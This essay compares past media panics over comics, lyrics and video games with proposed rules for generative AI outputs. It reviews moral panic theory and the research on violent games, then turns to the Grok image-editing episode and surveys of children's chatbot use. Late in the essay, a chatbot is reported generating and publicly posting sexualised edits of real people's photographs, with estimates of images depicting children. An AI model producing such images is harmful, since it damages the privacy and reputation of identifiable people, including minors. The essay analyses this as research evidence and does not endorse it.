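# Lessons from earlier media panics for regulating generative AI outputs

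## Media panics and the rules that follow them

A media panic is a wave of public alarm about a new medium, usually about its effect on children, that observers judge out of proportion to the danger. In the United States, comic books set one off in the late 1940s, rock and rap records in the 1980s, and video games in the 1990s. Each panic led to a rule that outlasted it: a publishers' code for comics, a warning label for records, and age ratings for games. Legislators and companies now face similar demands for rules on the text, images, audio and conversation that generative AI produces, and opponents often cite the earlier episodes as a warning. The strength of that warning depends on what counts as a panic and whether the earlier fears were excessive.

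### Moral panic and media panic

The idea of a moral panic comes from sociology. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), Stanley Cohen studied the British reaction to scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside towns in the early 1960s. Cohen thought the reaction was far larger than the scuffles, and that societies go through such episodes every now and then. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) divides Cohen's description into six steps. A condition, an event or a group comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media portray it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand against it. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The authorities work out a way of coping or, more often, fall back on an old one. Then the condition disappears, sinks from view or gets worse. Cohen called the people who come to embody the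 threat "folk devils".

Cohen did not think the sequence was inevitable. Some panics leave only a memory, while others change the law. After the panic over the Mods and Rockers, Parliament toughened a drugs bill it was already considering and passed a new measure on criminal damage, which Cohen saw as at least as much a ritual as a remedy.

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda took a different approach in 1994. Instead of a sequence they gave five indicators by which to recognise a moral panic:

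- Concern: worry about some group's behaviour rises, and opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying register the rise.
- Hostility: people come to regard the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: a fair part of society, though not necessarily all of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- Disproportion: the concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant.
- Volatility: the panic erupts suddenly and subsides quickly.

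Kirsten Drotner, a Danish media scholar, narrowed the idea to new media. In *Screen Savers*, which compares the reactions to film and to video games, Critcher quotes the five characteristics that Drotner gave in 1999. First, older media start the discussion and carry it, as when newspapers debate television. Second, the tone is emotional, and the medium is judged either good or bad, mostly bad. Third, the discussion is among adults and about children and young people. Fourth, many of those who lead it have a professional stake in it, as librarians, critics or academics. Fifth, the episode develops like a story. It begins, often with a single case, peaks when a public or professional body intervenes, and ends when the problem seems to be solved.

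Neither of Critcher's two cases fits the models perfectly. In Britain the argument over children and cinema went on for decades, and much of it was calm. As Home Secretary in 1916, Herbert Samuel reported that chief constables almost unanimously blamed films for a rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that cinema probably prevented more crime than it caused. Britain nevertheless acquired a film censorship board. With video games the alarm was loudest in the United States, where constitutional protection of speech blocked most attempts to legislate, while calmer countries extended their existing film and video classification to games. The intensity of a panic is therefore a poor guide to how much regulation follows, which also depends on a country's existing legal framework.

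### Why the research starts again each time

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and compared their listening to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. By then Americans owned about 44 million radios, up from 1.5 million in 1923. Orben (2020) begins *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* with this study and finds nearly identical questions about addiction in later work on comics, television, video games and social media. Orben, a psychologist, explains the repetition as a four-stage cycle.

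A media panic begins with panic creation, when a new technology takes up a visible share of children's time and adults connect it with a problem they already worry about, such as youth crime or teenage depression. Technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it, encourages this connection. In one survey, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped.

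Orben calls the next stage political outsourcing. Politicians gain from standing up for children against an industry, and a new medium is an easier target than inequality or poor schooling. But they leave the search for an answer to scientists, and the funding and prestige attract psychologists.

Those psychologists then repeat work already done on earlier media. Their field developed in response to a series of practical worries and has no agreed theory of how media affect people, so they have no framework for applying findings about one medium to the next. Early studies treat the new technology as a single thing and children as a single audience, and ask whether the technology harms children. Later studies find that the answer depends on the child's age and temperament, the content, and the reasons for using the technology. Researchers had reached that point with film by 1933 and with radio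 by 1941, but they return to the crude question when the next medium arrives. They split into rival camps, which go on disagreeing because they have no shared standard for settling their disputes.

In the last stage, policymakers need an answer before researchers have one. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects become apparent, society has built so much around it that controlling it is slow and expensive. Usually nobody resolves the question. People start to worry about a newer technology instead, the old one becomes an ordinary part of life, and the cycle begins again.

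In the case of television, research came late, but officials also used the existing evidence selectively, which faster research would not fix. According to Orben, Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues had already found that television did not make children more aggressive, yet an American task force later named television violence as a major contributor to violence in the country.

Orben expects that a seriously harmful technology will appear sooner or later, and proposes that governments decide early on incomplete evidence, monitor the results and correct the policy as they go. Orben asks researchers to study a particular use of a technology in a particular population over a stated period, and to report how large the effect is. Orben is less supportive of the precautionary principle, under which a provider must show that a product is harmless before it may spread, because that approach tends to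 count a technology's harms and overlook its benefits.

### Comics, music and games

The panic over comics ran from 1948 to 1955. Magazine articles spread the alarm in 1948, and schools and parish groups burned comics in public. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comics for delinquency, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings. The main result was the Comics Code, which publishers wrote themselves under threat of legislation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) dates the code to 26 October 1954. The subcommittee issued its report in 1955, after the code was in force.

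In 1985 the Parents Music Resource Center, a group of well-connected Washington parents, campaigned against sexual and violent lyrics, and a Senate committee held a hearing on the issue. Record companies agreed that autumn to label explicit albums. In 1990 their trade association introduced a uniform "Parental Advisory" label, which is still in use.

The US Senate held a hearing on video game violence in December 1993, and *Mortal Kombat* was among the games shown. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994 to give games age ratings. Some states went further and passed their own laws. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's restriction on selling violent games to minors, but the industry's ratings remained in use.

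All three industries thus regulated themselves, writing and enforcing rules that no statute required. The comics code came about six months after the first Senate hearing, far too soon for anyone to have tested Wertham's claims.

### What a generative AI output is

A generative AI output is the text, image, audio, video or conversation that a model produces in response to a request. The developer first trains the model on a very large collection of existing material, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts such material well. A language model then writes one fragment of text at a time. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is, given the request and the text so far, and the system picks one, adds it and repeats. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually remove it, guided by the user's description. Because the process involves chance,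 the same request can produce different results.

A comic or a record is finished before it reaches the public, so an editor or record company can review it once, and that decision covers every copy. A generative model produces its output only when a user asks for it. The developer can choose the training material, test sample requests, and filter inputs and outputs, but these are all judgments about how the system is likely to behave. Nobody can read in advance what it will write for a particular person. Long conversations are even harder to predict, because each reply depends on what the user and the model wrote earlier.

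This contrast has exceptions. Players of online games also encounter content that no rating board reviewed, such as what other players say. Once someone posts an AI-generated image, it is as fixed as any photograph, so a platform can review it in the usual way. The older rules therefore apply more easily to sharing outputs than to generating them.

### Objections to arguing from past panics

Calling a reaction disproportionate requires knowing how large the harm was. Critics of the moral panic concept, among them the criminologist P. A. J. Waddington in 1986 and Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders in 2002, argued that nobody can measure fear against harm. In *Moral panics and disproportionality*, Goode (2008) replies that the critics contradict themselves by claiming both that fear and threat have no common measure and that the fear was a reasonable response to the threat. Goode's test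 case is the alarm over LSD in the 1960s, when the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called the drug a greater danger than the Vietnam War. A 1967 paper in *Science* reporting that LSD damaged chromosomes became national news, but the detailed refutation in 1971 did not. Alcohol attracted little outrage, although its harm to unborn children is far better documented.

Goode draws some clues to disproportion from such cases. Atrocity stories turn out to be false, people cite the worst outcomes as typical, words like "epidemic" and "plague" multiply, and politicians propose to suspend constitutional guarantees. These clues are useful, but most concern how people talk, and people also talk wildly about real dangers. The comparison with alcohol is stronger because it compares two harms, but it requires evidence about both, which nobody has in the early years of a medium. At that point, both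 those who raise the alarm and those who call it excessive are estimating the harm.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, adds that some of the disagreement is moral rather than factual. Observers may be able to establish how often something happens and what damage it does, but still disagree about whether it is a grave moral wrong. Sociologists seldom speak of panic when they share the moral concern. Garland's best example is Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown and set out to show the same of child pornography on the internet. Jenkins instead found a large and neglected problem, and published a book in 2001 to raise concern about it.

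That case points to a selection problem. People remember an episode as a panic because the fear later faded, while they remember justified alarms as the discovery of a hazard or the start of a reform. A list of past panics will therefore contain almost nothing but mistaken fears, however often public alarm is right, so it cannot be used to estimate the odds that the next alarm is mistaken. That estimate would require a list of all alarms about new media, compiled without regard to how they ended.

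A fear can fade even when the danger was real. Critcher lists several reasons why panics end: a fresher problem displaces the old one, a new law seems to settle the matter, controls reduce the problem itself, or critics discredit the people who raised the alarm. Only the last counts against the original fear. Dickinson's history includes, alongside novels and comics, a nineteenth-century fear of elevators that receded along with the danger. Dickinson reports that early hoists did fail, often with catastrophic results, and passengers slowly came to accept elevators after Elisha Otis invented a brake that caught the falling car.

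People also use the word "panic" to discredit the fears it describes. Garland observes that it is almost always an outsider's description, and that those it describes would reject it. In 2023 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, described a "Tech Panic Cycle" of rising and falling fear and urged governments to pause rules aimed at generative AI. Dickinson uses the history to argue that general law, such as defamation law, can already deal with most of what AI does. K D (2026), in *Moral Panic to Permanent Law*, a post for the Center for Online Safety and Liberty, holds that panics always fade but the censorship they produce remains law permanently.

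Such arguments combine two claims. The first, that the fears were mistaken, suffers from the selection problem. The second, that rules outlast the alarm that produced them, may be true even where the alarm was justified. Garland also notes that panics create systems of control that persist. But "for good" is too strong, because the Comics Code no longer operates. A history made up only of panics also leaves out the opposite failure, which Garland points to, where a society under-reacts to something terrible. Cohen studied this failure later in life and called it denial.

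A newer objection is that alarm about AI differs in kind from earlier panics. In Cohen's model, the people who sound the alarm stand outside the group they condemn. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, point out that many of the loudest warnings about AI come from the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build it, and that the folk devil is an imagined, all-powerful machine rather than a marginal group. In their view, the warnings work as advertising, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful. The warnings also support licensing schemes that established firms can afford and small competitors cannot, and they draw attention away from present harms such as pollution and the taking of data.

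The observation about who is speaking is sound, but the inference about motive is weaker, because a company can profit from a warning that its leaders sincerely believe. The inversion is also not entirely new. Garland recounts how producers of Acid House, a style of dance music, tried hard to provoke a panic about the drug ecstasy at raves to get free publicity. Unlike some AI developers, however, they were not asking for regulation.

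The argument is also limited because it deals mainly with fears of catastrophe from machines that escape human control, and much less with outputs such as a chatbot's messages to a teenager or an image generated from a classmate's photograph. Luccioni and LaCroix offer one brief example of the second kind, AI companions. They describe a more familiar pattern there, in which the public fears isolation and the replacement of human relationships, and empirical studies often find those initial fears exaggerated.

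## Research on harm from comics, music and video games

The case against comics rested largely on one psychiatrist's accounts of his patients. Researchers have done a few laboratory experiments on song lyrics and several hundred studies of video games. Psychologists still disagree about what the video game studies show.

### Wertham's case files

Fredric Wertham was a German-born forensic psychiatrist in New York. By the 1940s he spent much of his time treating children whom schools, welfare agencies, police and courts had identified as delinquent. In *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies*, Tilley (2019) traces the cases in *Seduction of the Innocent* mainly to a public hospital in Brooklyn, a low-cost clinic in Harlem that Wertham co-founded, and a Quaker centre that helped people arrested for homosexual acts. The case files contain interview notes, psychological tests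 and court reports. Nearly all the young patients read comics, and Wertham saw this as both a cause and a symptom of their troubles.

Wertham's method was fundamentally flawed because it had no comparison group. Market surveys of the time found that more than 90% of American children read comics, so almost any group of children, delinquent or well-behaved, would have been mostly comics readers. His book also had no citations or bibliography, so readers could not check his claims against the records.

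In 2010, the Library of Congress made Wertham's papers widely available. Carol Tilley, a library scholar at the University of Illinois, looked for the many letters Wertham said he had received from librarians and found about a dozen. She also noticed that children's words in his files did not match their words in his book. Tilley set out the falsifications in *Seducing the Innocent* (2012).

The University of Illinois News Bureau, in *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, describes several discrepancies between Fredric Wertham's case notes and his book *Seduction of the Innocent*. Carlisle, a 15-year-old whom Wertham was counselling for truancy and petty theft, said he had learned about burglaries and holdups from one comic. In the book, his remarks appear to come from five boys, aged 13 to 15, in different settings. Wertham left out Carlisle's comment that he had also learned about robbery from films. Another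 patient, a 13-year-old on probation, had sexually abused a younger boy, and Wertham presented him as a devoted reader of *Batman*. According to the notes, he preferred *Superman*, *Crime Does Not Pay* and war comics, and the other boy had previously sexually assaulted him.

In a third case, the book describes an 11-year-old named Gerald who fired a BB gun at a policeman and had learned contempt for the law from comics. Tilley identified him as Richard, a 12-year-old patient of Wertham's colleague Hilde Mosse. Richard was with the group that night but did not own a BB gun, and a different boy fired the shot.

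These findings undermine Wertham's credibility, but they do not show that comics were harmless. Tilley noted in Boing Boing (2013) that some of his evidence was unaltered, and Carlisle really did describe a comic as a lesson in burglary. However, a boy's account of where he learned to steal is weak evidence. Tilley's more sympathetic reading of Richard's file is also weak evidence. She suggests that Captain Marvel, an ordinary person who becomes strong, gave hope to a child whom older boys had abused. To find out whether crime comics made children more delinquent, researchers would have had to compare similar children who read different amounts of them.

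### Violent lyrics

There is much less research on lyrics than on games. In *Exposure to Violent Media* (2003), the psychologists Craig Anderson, Nicholas Carnagey and Janie Eubanks reported five experiments with more than 500 college students. The students listened to a violent or a nonviolent song, then rated their own hostility or did word tasks, such as completing the fragment "h_t", which can become "hat" or "hit". Violent songs raised hostile feelings and aggressive thoughts. In the first experiment both songs were by the same rock band, so musical style was less likely to explain the difference.

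Peter Fischer and Tobias Greitemeyer then measured behaviour in *Music and Aggression* (2006). Men who had heard misogynous lyrics poured more hot chilli sauce for a woman to eat than for a man. Neither project followed listeners beyond the session, so they can't show how years of listening affect a teenager. They support only the narrower conclusion that lyrics can briefly change a listener's mood and treatment of a stranger.

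### How laboratories measure aggression

Psychologists cannot ethically let volunteers hurt each other, so they use harmless substitutes. In *How Long Do the Short-Term Violent Video Game Effects Last?*, Barlett, Branch and colleagues (2009) used hot sauce to measure aggression. In their first experiment, 91 American students played either *Mortal Kombat: Deadly Alliance* or a tennis game for 15 minutes. They then took part in what they were told was a separate study of food preferences. Each student prepared a cup of sauce for a fictitious person who supposedly disliked spicy food and would have to eat all of it. The researchers excluded 12 students who had not believed the story and combined the amount of sauce and its hotness into one score. The *Mortal Kombat* players scored higher. From a second experiment with varying delays, the researchers estimated that the effect on behaviour lasted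 between four and nine minutes.

The most common measure of aggression is the noise-blast task, formally called the Competitive Reaction Time Task. Participants believe they are racing an opponent to react to a signal, often over 25 rounds. The winner of each round blasts the loser with noise, choosing its volume and sometimes its length. The opponent is a computer program that follows a preset or random pattern. Researchers treat louder and longer blasts as more aggressive.

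Researchers then have to turn up to 25 pairs of volume and duration settings into a score. Some have used only the first round, the average volume, volume multiplied by duration, or the number of very loud blasts. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, applied 13 scoring methods to data from their own experiments. In one experiment, 84 people had played either a gory or a toned-down version of a shooting game. Those who played the gory version chose the loudest settings significantly more often, which counts as more aggression, but they also chose the quietest settings more often, which counts as less. The groups' average volume did not differ significantly. The same data could therefore support a report that violent games increase aggression, decrease it or have no effect.

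Flexible scoring also produces false positives. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. If a game has no effect and a researcher tries 13 independent scores, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Real scores overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) report in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* that researchers had scored the task in more than 155 ways across some 125 papers.

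In *The competitive reaction time task*, Warburton and Bushman (2019) defend the task's flexible scoring because different scores suit different questions, and they see little evidence that researchers have misused it. For example, the first round measures unprovoked aggression, while later rounds also measure retaliation. This is a good reason to have several scores, but choosing one after seeing the data can still bias the result. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to an analysis beforehand.

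A second difficulty is that violent games tend to differ from nonviolent ones in other ways. Barlett's students found *Mortal Kombat* more exciting than tennis, but adjusting for this did not remove the effect. *The Effect of Video Game Competition and Violence on Aggressive Behavior* (Adachi and Willoughby, 2011) matched a violent and a nonviolent game on competitiveness, difficulty and pace, and found no difference in the hot sauce that players served. In a second experiment, players served more sauce after more competitive games, whether or not the games were violent. *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio* (Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of a game that played identically but had different graphics, sounds and story. The violent version did not make players more aggressive. If competition is the cause, age ratings based on blood and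 gore target the wrong feature.

Most of these experiments last less than an hour. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) instead assigned adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V*, *The Sims 3* or no game for two months. They found no significant increase in aggression from the violent game, but a study of adults is only indirect evidence about children.

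### Estimates from surveys and meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines many studies into an average effect, often expressed as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Craig Anderson and colleagues published the largest on violent games in 2010. It covered more than 130 research reports on experiments, one-time surveys and studies that followed players over time, with over 130,000 participants in total. The average correlation between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour was about 0.19, or 0.24 in the studies they judged to have the best methods. They concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggression.

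Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist and prominent sceptic, estimated a much lower correlation with aggressive behaviour, 0.06, in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015). He pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents, preferring results that controlled for other influences on aggression.

One-time surveys cannot show whether violent games make children aggressive or aggressive children choose violent games. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) therefore included only studies that measured play first and physical aggression between three months and four years later. The 24 studies had over 17,000 participants, and the average age in each study was between 9 and 19. After controlling for initial aggression, violent game play one standard deviation above average predicted later aggression about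 0.11 standard deviations above average. With every available control, this fell to 0.08. Prescott and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than others.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, preregistered a similar analysis of 28 samples with about 21,000 young people. They estimated a correlation of 0.059, close to the Prescott team's figure, but had decided in advance that anything under 0.10 would not support the hypothesis. Effects were also smaller over longer periods, whereas one would expect them to be larger if harm accumulated.

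Przybylski and Weinstein ran a preregistered survey of 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds, each with a parent or other carer. The teenagers named the games they played most and how long they played. A coder looked up whether Europe's official ratings listed each game as violent, and the carers reported behaviour such as fighting and bullying. The survey therefore didn't rely on teenagers to rate the violence of their games or report the behaviour being studied. After allowing for sex and for how aggressive the teenagers considered themselves, Przybylski and Weinstein found a correlation of 0.01 between playing violent games and the behaviour carers reported, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10.

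That interval excludes 0.21, the average from earlier surveys that they had set out to test, but includes 0.06 and 0.08. Their main finding of no association is therefore compatible with the positive finding from Prescott's team.

*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalyses the same British data and attributes the null result partly to excessive statistical control. Teenagers' self-rated aggression correlated strongly with their carers' reports, at 0.62 for physical aggression. If years of violent games had made the teenagers more aggressive, adjusting for self-rated aggression would remove part of that effect. With fewer controls and a new measure of violent play, the reanalysis found the usual positive relationship. The objection to the controls is reasonable, but it does not support an effect as large as 0.21, because the correlation between violent play and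 aggressive behaviour was only 0.08 even before any adjustment. The changes in the reanalysis were also chosen after the original result was public, which reintroduces the flexibility that preregistration had removed.

### Why similar numbers lead to opposite conclusions

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Anderson's correlation of 0.19 between playing violent video games and aggression means they share 3.6% of their variation, while Ferguson's 0.06 means they share 0.36%. Anderson's correlation is about three times Ferguson's, but the shared variation is about ten times as large. On either estimate, more than 96% of the variation in aggression is unrelated to playing violent games.

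A display that the statisticians Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin proposed in 1982 makes these correlations look larger. Suppose researchers divide children into equal halves twice, first into heavy and light players of violent games and then into more and less aggressive children. A correlation of 0.19 would put about 59.5% of the heavy players in the more aggressive half, against 40.5% of the light players. With a correlation of 0.06, the figures would be 53% and 47%. Among a million heavy players, 53% is 30,000 more children than an even split would give.

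The best argument for taking small effects seriously is that violent games are common. In the British survey, 68% of boys and 49% of girls had played at least one in the past month. A small increase in aggression in each of them could matter more to a country than a large increase in a few. However, this argument requires the correlation to be causal, and moving into the upper half of a questionnaire scale may mean a few more arguments or shoves. We can't infer from it how many children would commit a serious assault.

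In Scientific American, the psychologist Douglas Gentile described media violence as one risk factor among several, neither the largest nor the smallest, and worth attention. Ferguson thought the same results, from Prescott's team, showed an effect too small to mean anything. A sceptic in the NZ Herald said that by the same standard we would have to ban potatoes or eyeglasses. That comparison is about correlation, though, and parents may reasonably care about a small effect if it is real and easy to avoid.

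Whether violent video games have a real effect on aggression depends partly on publication bias. In 2017 Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed Anderson's data and concluded that the effects in experiments were very small once they corrected for missing null results. They found particularly strong signs of bias among the studies that Anderson's team had rated best. Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern* (2017) that those corrections perform poorly. Using a wider set of methods, they found less bias and effects that were not very small. Both sides had to estimate the results of unpublished studies, so their answers depended heavily on the correction they used. The correction made little difference to the survey average of 0.21, but surveys are the weakest evidence of cause.

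Supporters of the link add, as does *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, that a modest effect will inevitably produce some null results. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 100 people has only about a one-in-six chance of finding a statistically significant effect. But this also supports the sceptics, because if most small studies should miss an effect of that size, a literature in which they mostly report finding one probably leaves out null results or reflects flexible scoring.

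### Individual players over time and national crime rates

The newest dispute concerns a long-term study of Czech adolescents. In *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024) surveyed them every six months, starting at age 11. They separated whether adolescents who play more violent games are more aggressive than others from whether an adolescent becomes more aggressive than usual after playing more violent games than usual. Comparing each adolescent with their own usual behavior removes stable influences such as temperament and family background. They found no significant effect of violent play on later aggression.

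Teng and Bushman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*. They found that adolescents who played more violent games were considerably more aggressive than others, but that within individuals the association was negative. They argued that long-term harm had built up before the study began, and so appeared mainly as a difference between adolescents.

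Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, answered that accumulated harm should make the pattern differ between older and younger participants, and neither analysis found such a difference. They also found errors in the reanalysis. For example, one participant's three games had violence scores of 2, 4 and 3, but the dataset gave the average as 4. They acknowledged that some of their own results depended on how they measured violent play, but no version consistently supported the General Aggression Model, which holds that repeated exposure to violence makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily and so makes aggressive behaviour more likely. Lacko and colleagues object that if positive, null and negative results all count in the model's favour, no result could refute it.

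Dolan (2026), in *Massive analysis of longitudinal data links social media to poorer youth mental health*, reports on a large review that associated heavy digital media use, particularly social media, with depression, behavioural problems and substance use. The review also found that video games may slightly improve some mental skills. These results concern digital media in general and do not settle the argument about violent content.

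In *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (2016), the economists Scott Cunningham, Benjamin Engelstätter and Michael Ward compared weekly sales of popular video games in the United States with reported crime. Sales rise and fall for many reasons, so they used critics' ratings to isolate the increases that followed the release of well-reviewed games. They found no evidence that violent games increased crime and some indication that they reduced it, possibly because people playing at home are not out committing offences. The study is good evidence against a wave of violence after each popular release, but it could easily miss a slow change in behaviour over years, or aggression too minor for anyone to report to the police.

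### The American Psychological Association's position

In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) adopted a resolution that treated violent games as a cause of aggression and called for less violence in games for children. A task force it later appointed to review newer research reported in August 2015 that violent game use was consistently related to aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and to reduced empathy. But the task force found too little evidence to say whether the relationship extended to criminal violence or delinquency, according to the APA's announcement in PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* (2015). In the accompanying resolution, quoted in Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real-world aggression*, the APA called the link with aggressive behaviour "one of the most studied and best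 established" in the field.

Many psychologists disagreed, including some within the American Psychological Association. In March 2017 the association's media psychology division approved a statement from its News Media, Public Education and Public Policy Committee that criticised journalists and politicians for blaming real-world violence on games. The division saw little scientific support for the connection and feared that blaming games distracted from known causes of violence. The Supreme Court had already found the research unpersuasive when it struck down California's sales restriction in 2011.

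The association revised its resolution in 2020 because politicians and reporters had cited the 2015 version as evidence that games cause mass shootings, as GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* explains. In the new text, the association warned against that use and said there was insufficient evidence that games cause violent behaviour. It kept the finding on aggression. The 2020 task force, quoted by Gamepur, described the effect as "consistent and, on average, small".

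The Technology Liberation Front's *The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (2020) presented the American Psychological Association's revision of its 2015 resolution on video games as a gradual reversal. But it compared a 2015 sentence about aggression with a 2020 sentence about violence. Aggression includes insults and shoves, while psychologists usually reserve "violence" for serious physical harm. The APA changed its emphasis far more than its findings. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) considers the 2020 statement reasonable when read carefully, but says that such statements can confuse the public. People who had misread the 2015 resolution as proof that games cause shootings could now misread the 2020 one as proof that games have no effect.

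## Research on harm from generative AI outputs

Researchers who studied comics, lyrics and games mostly asked whether the content changed the people who consumed it. The same question now arises about people who talk to chatbots. But an AI output can also hurt someone it depicts, who may never have used the model, and it can mislead an audience such as voters. The evidence is strongest for harm to the people depicted. Researchers have run large experiments on users and voters, but few measure the outcomes people fear most.

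### Sexual images of real people

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature on the social network X. Users altered photographs of real people with requests such as "put her in a bikini", according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily. Grok posted the results publicly in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that a single public request on X could now do what had previously required someone who wanted a fake nude to find a capable tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and distribute it elsewhere.

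The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. With help from an AI classifier, it judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about three million of the 4.6 million images were sexualised. The CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

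The estimate that 23,000 of 4.6 million images showed sexualised children implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine consent. The CCDH's three million is therefore a count of sexualised images, not of victims, since some people may have edited pictures of themselves.

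X limited the feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok, of which 50,041 contained a generated image that they could still retrieve. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 of these in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. A human annotator reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. The figure is 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

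The 65% and 3% figures do not show that abuse fell, because the CCDH counted any sexualised image, whereas Fontana's team required an explicit request, a real person and a human check. The team's figure may also be slightly low, because they had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, and X may have removed the worst ones. The later study does show that Grok kept producing these images more than two months after the restrictions, and not in a single burst.

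Most requests were for edits short of full nudity, such as more revealing clothes (60.4% of cases), a sexualised outfit (54.1%) or see-through fabric (14.7%). A filter that blocks only words like "naked" would miss many of them. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so banning a few accounts would help, but 669 users made only one request each.

Four-fifths of the people depicted looked feminine. Fontana and colleagues also report that nearly a quarter were private individuals, but this figure is much less reliable because human annotators found that only 52% of the model's labels for people's public roles were correct. The boundaries of the category are also debatable. One example is a request to put Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume, which many people would call ridicule rather than sexual abuse.

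The case for acting against AI-generated sexualised images of real people rests on the harm to the person depicted, not on how the images affect viewers. Fredric Wertham, who campaigned against comic books in the 1950s, had to show that comics changed their readers and led them to do things they would not otherwise have done. If a student posts a sexualised image of a classmate, the classmate is an identifiable victim, and the image damages her privacy and reputation even if no viewer becomes more aggressive. Similarly, a person who sues a newspaper for libel does not have to prove that newspapers make their readers violent.

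Researchers have yet to measure how common and how severe the harm is. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Clare McGlynn and others, who interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse and heard of broken relationships, isolation and a feeling that life itself was under threat. Interviews like these show how bad the harm can be, but not how often the people depicted suffer it or whether a fake image hurts as much as a real one.

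The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material online, reported 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The totals depend partly on where its analysts look, but a change in searching is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

Some of this material depicts children who do not exist, so the argument from an identifiable victim does not apply to it. A ban on it has to rest on other grounds, such as the use of real abuse images in training or the time investigators lose trying to find the children. It could also rest on the claim that such images lead viewers to abuse children, but that is a claim about media effects and faces all the difficulties of the research on games.

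The evidence of harm from AI outputs that depict a real person is much stronger than anything legislators had on games. When the games industry set up its rating board in 1994, nobody could name a person whom a game had injured simply by existing. The major meta-analyses were still years away, and even now they concern small average differences in aggression.

### Surveys and trials of chatbot users

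Children have taken up chatbots faster than adults. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026 for *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17, compared with 64% for adults, and reports that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily.

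Far more child users mentioned homework as a reason (53%) than company or someone to talk to (9%, or about 7% of all the children online). A survey for Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) found that a similar share, 12%, used chatbots because they had no one else to speak with. In that survey, 35% of child users and 50% of vulnerable children said it felt like talking to a friend. These figures indicate how many children might be affected if companionship from a chatbot turns out to be harmful, but they don't measure harm.

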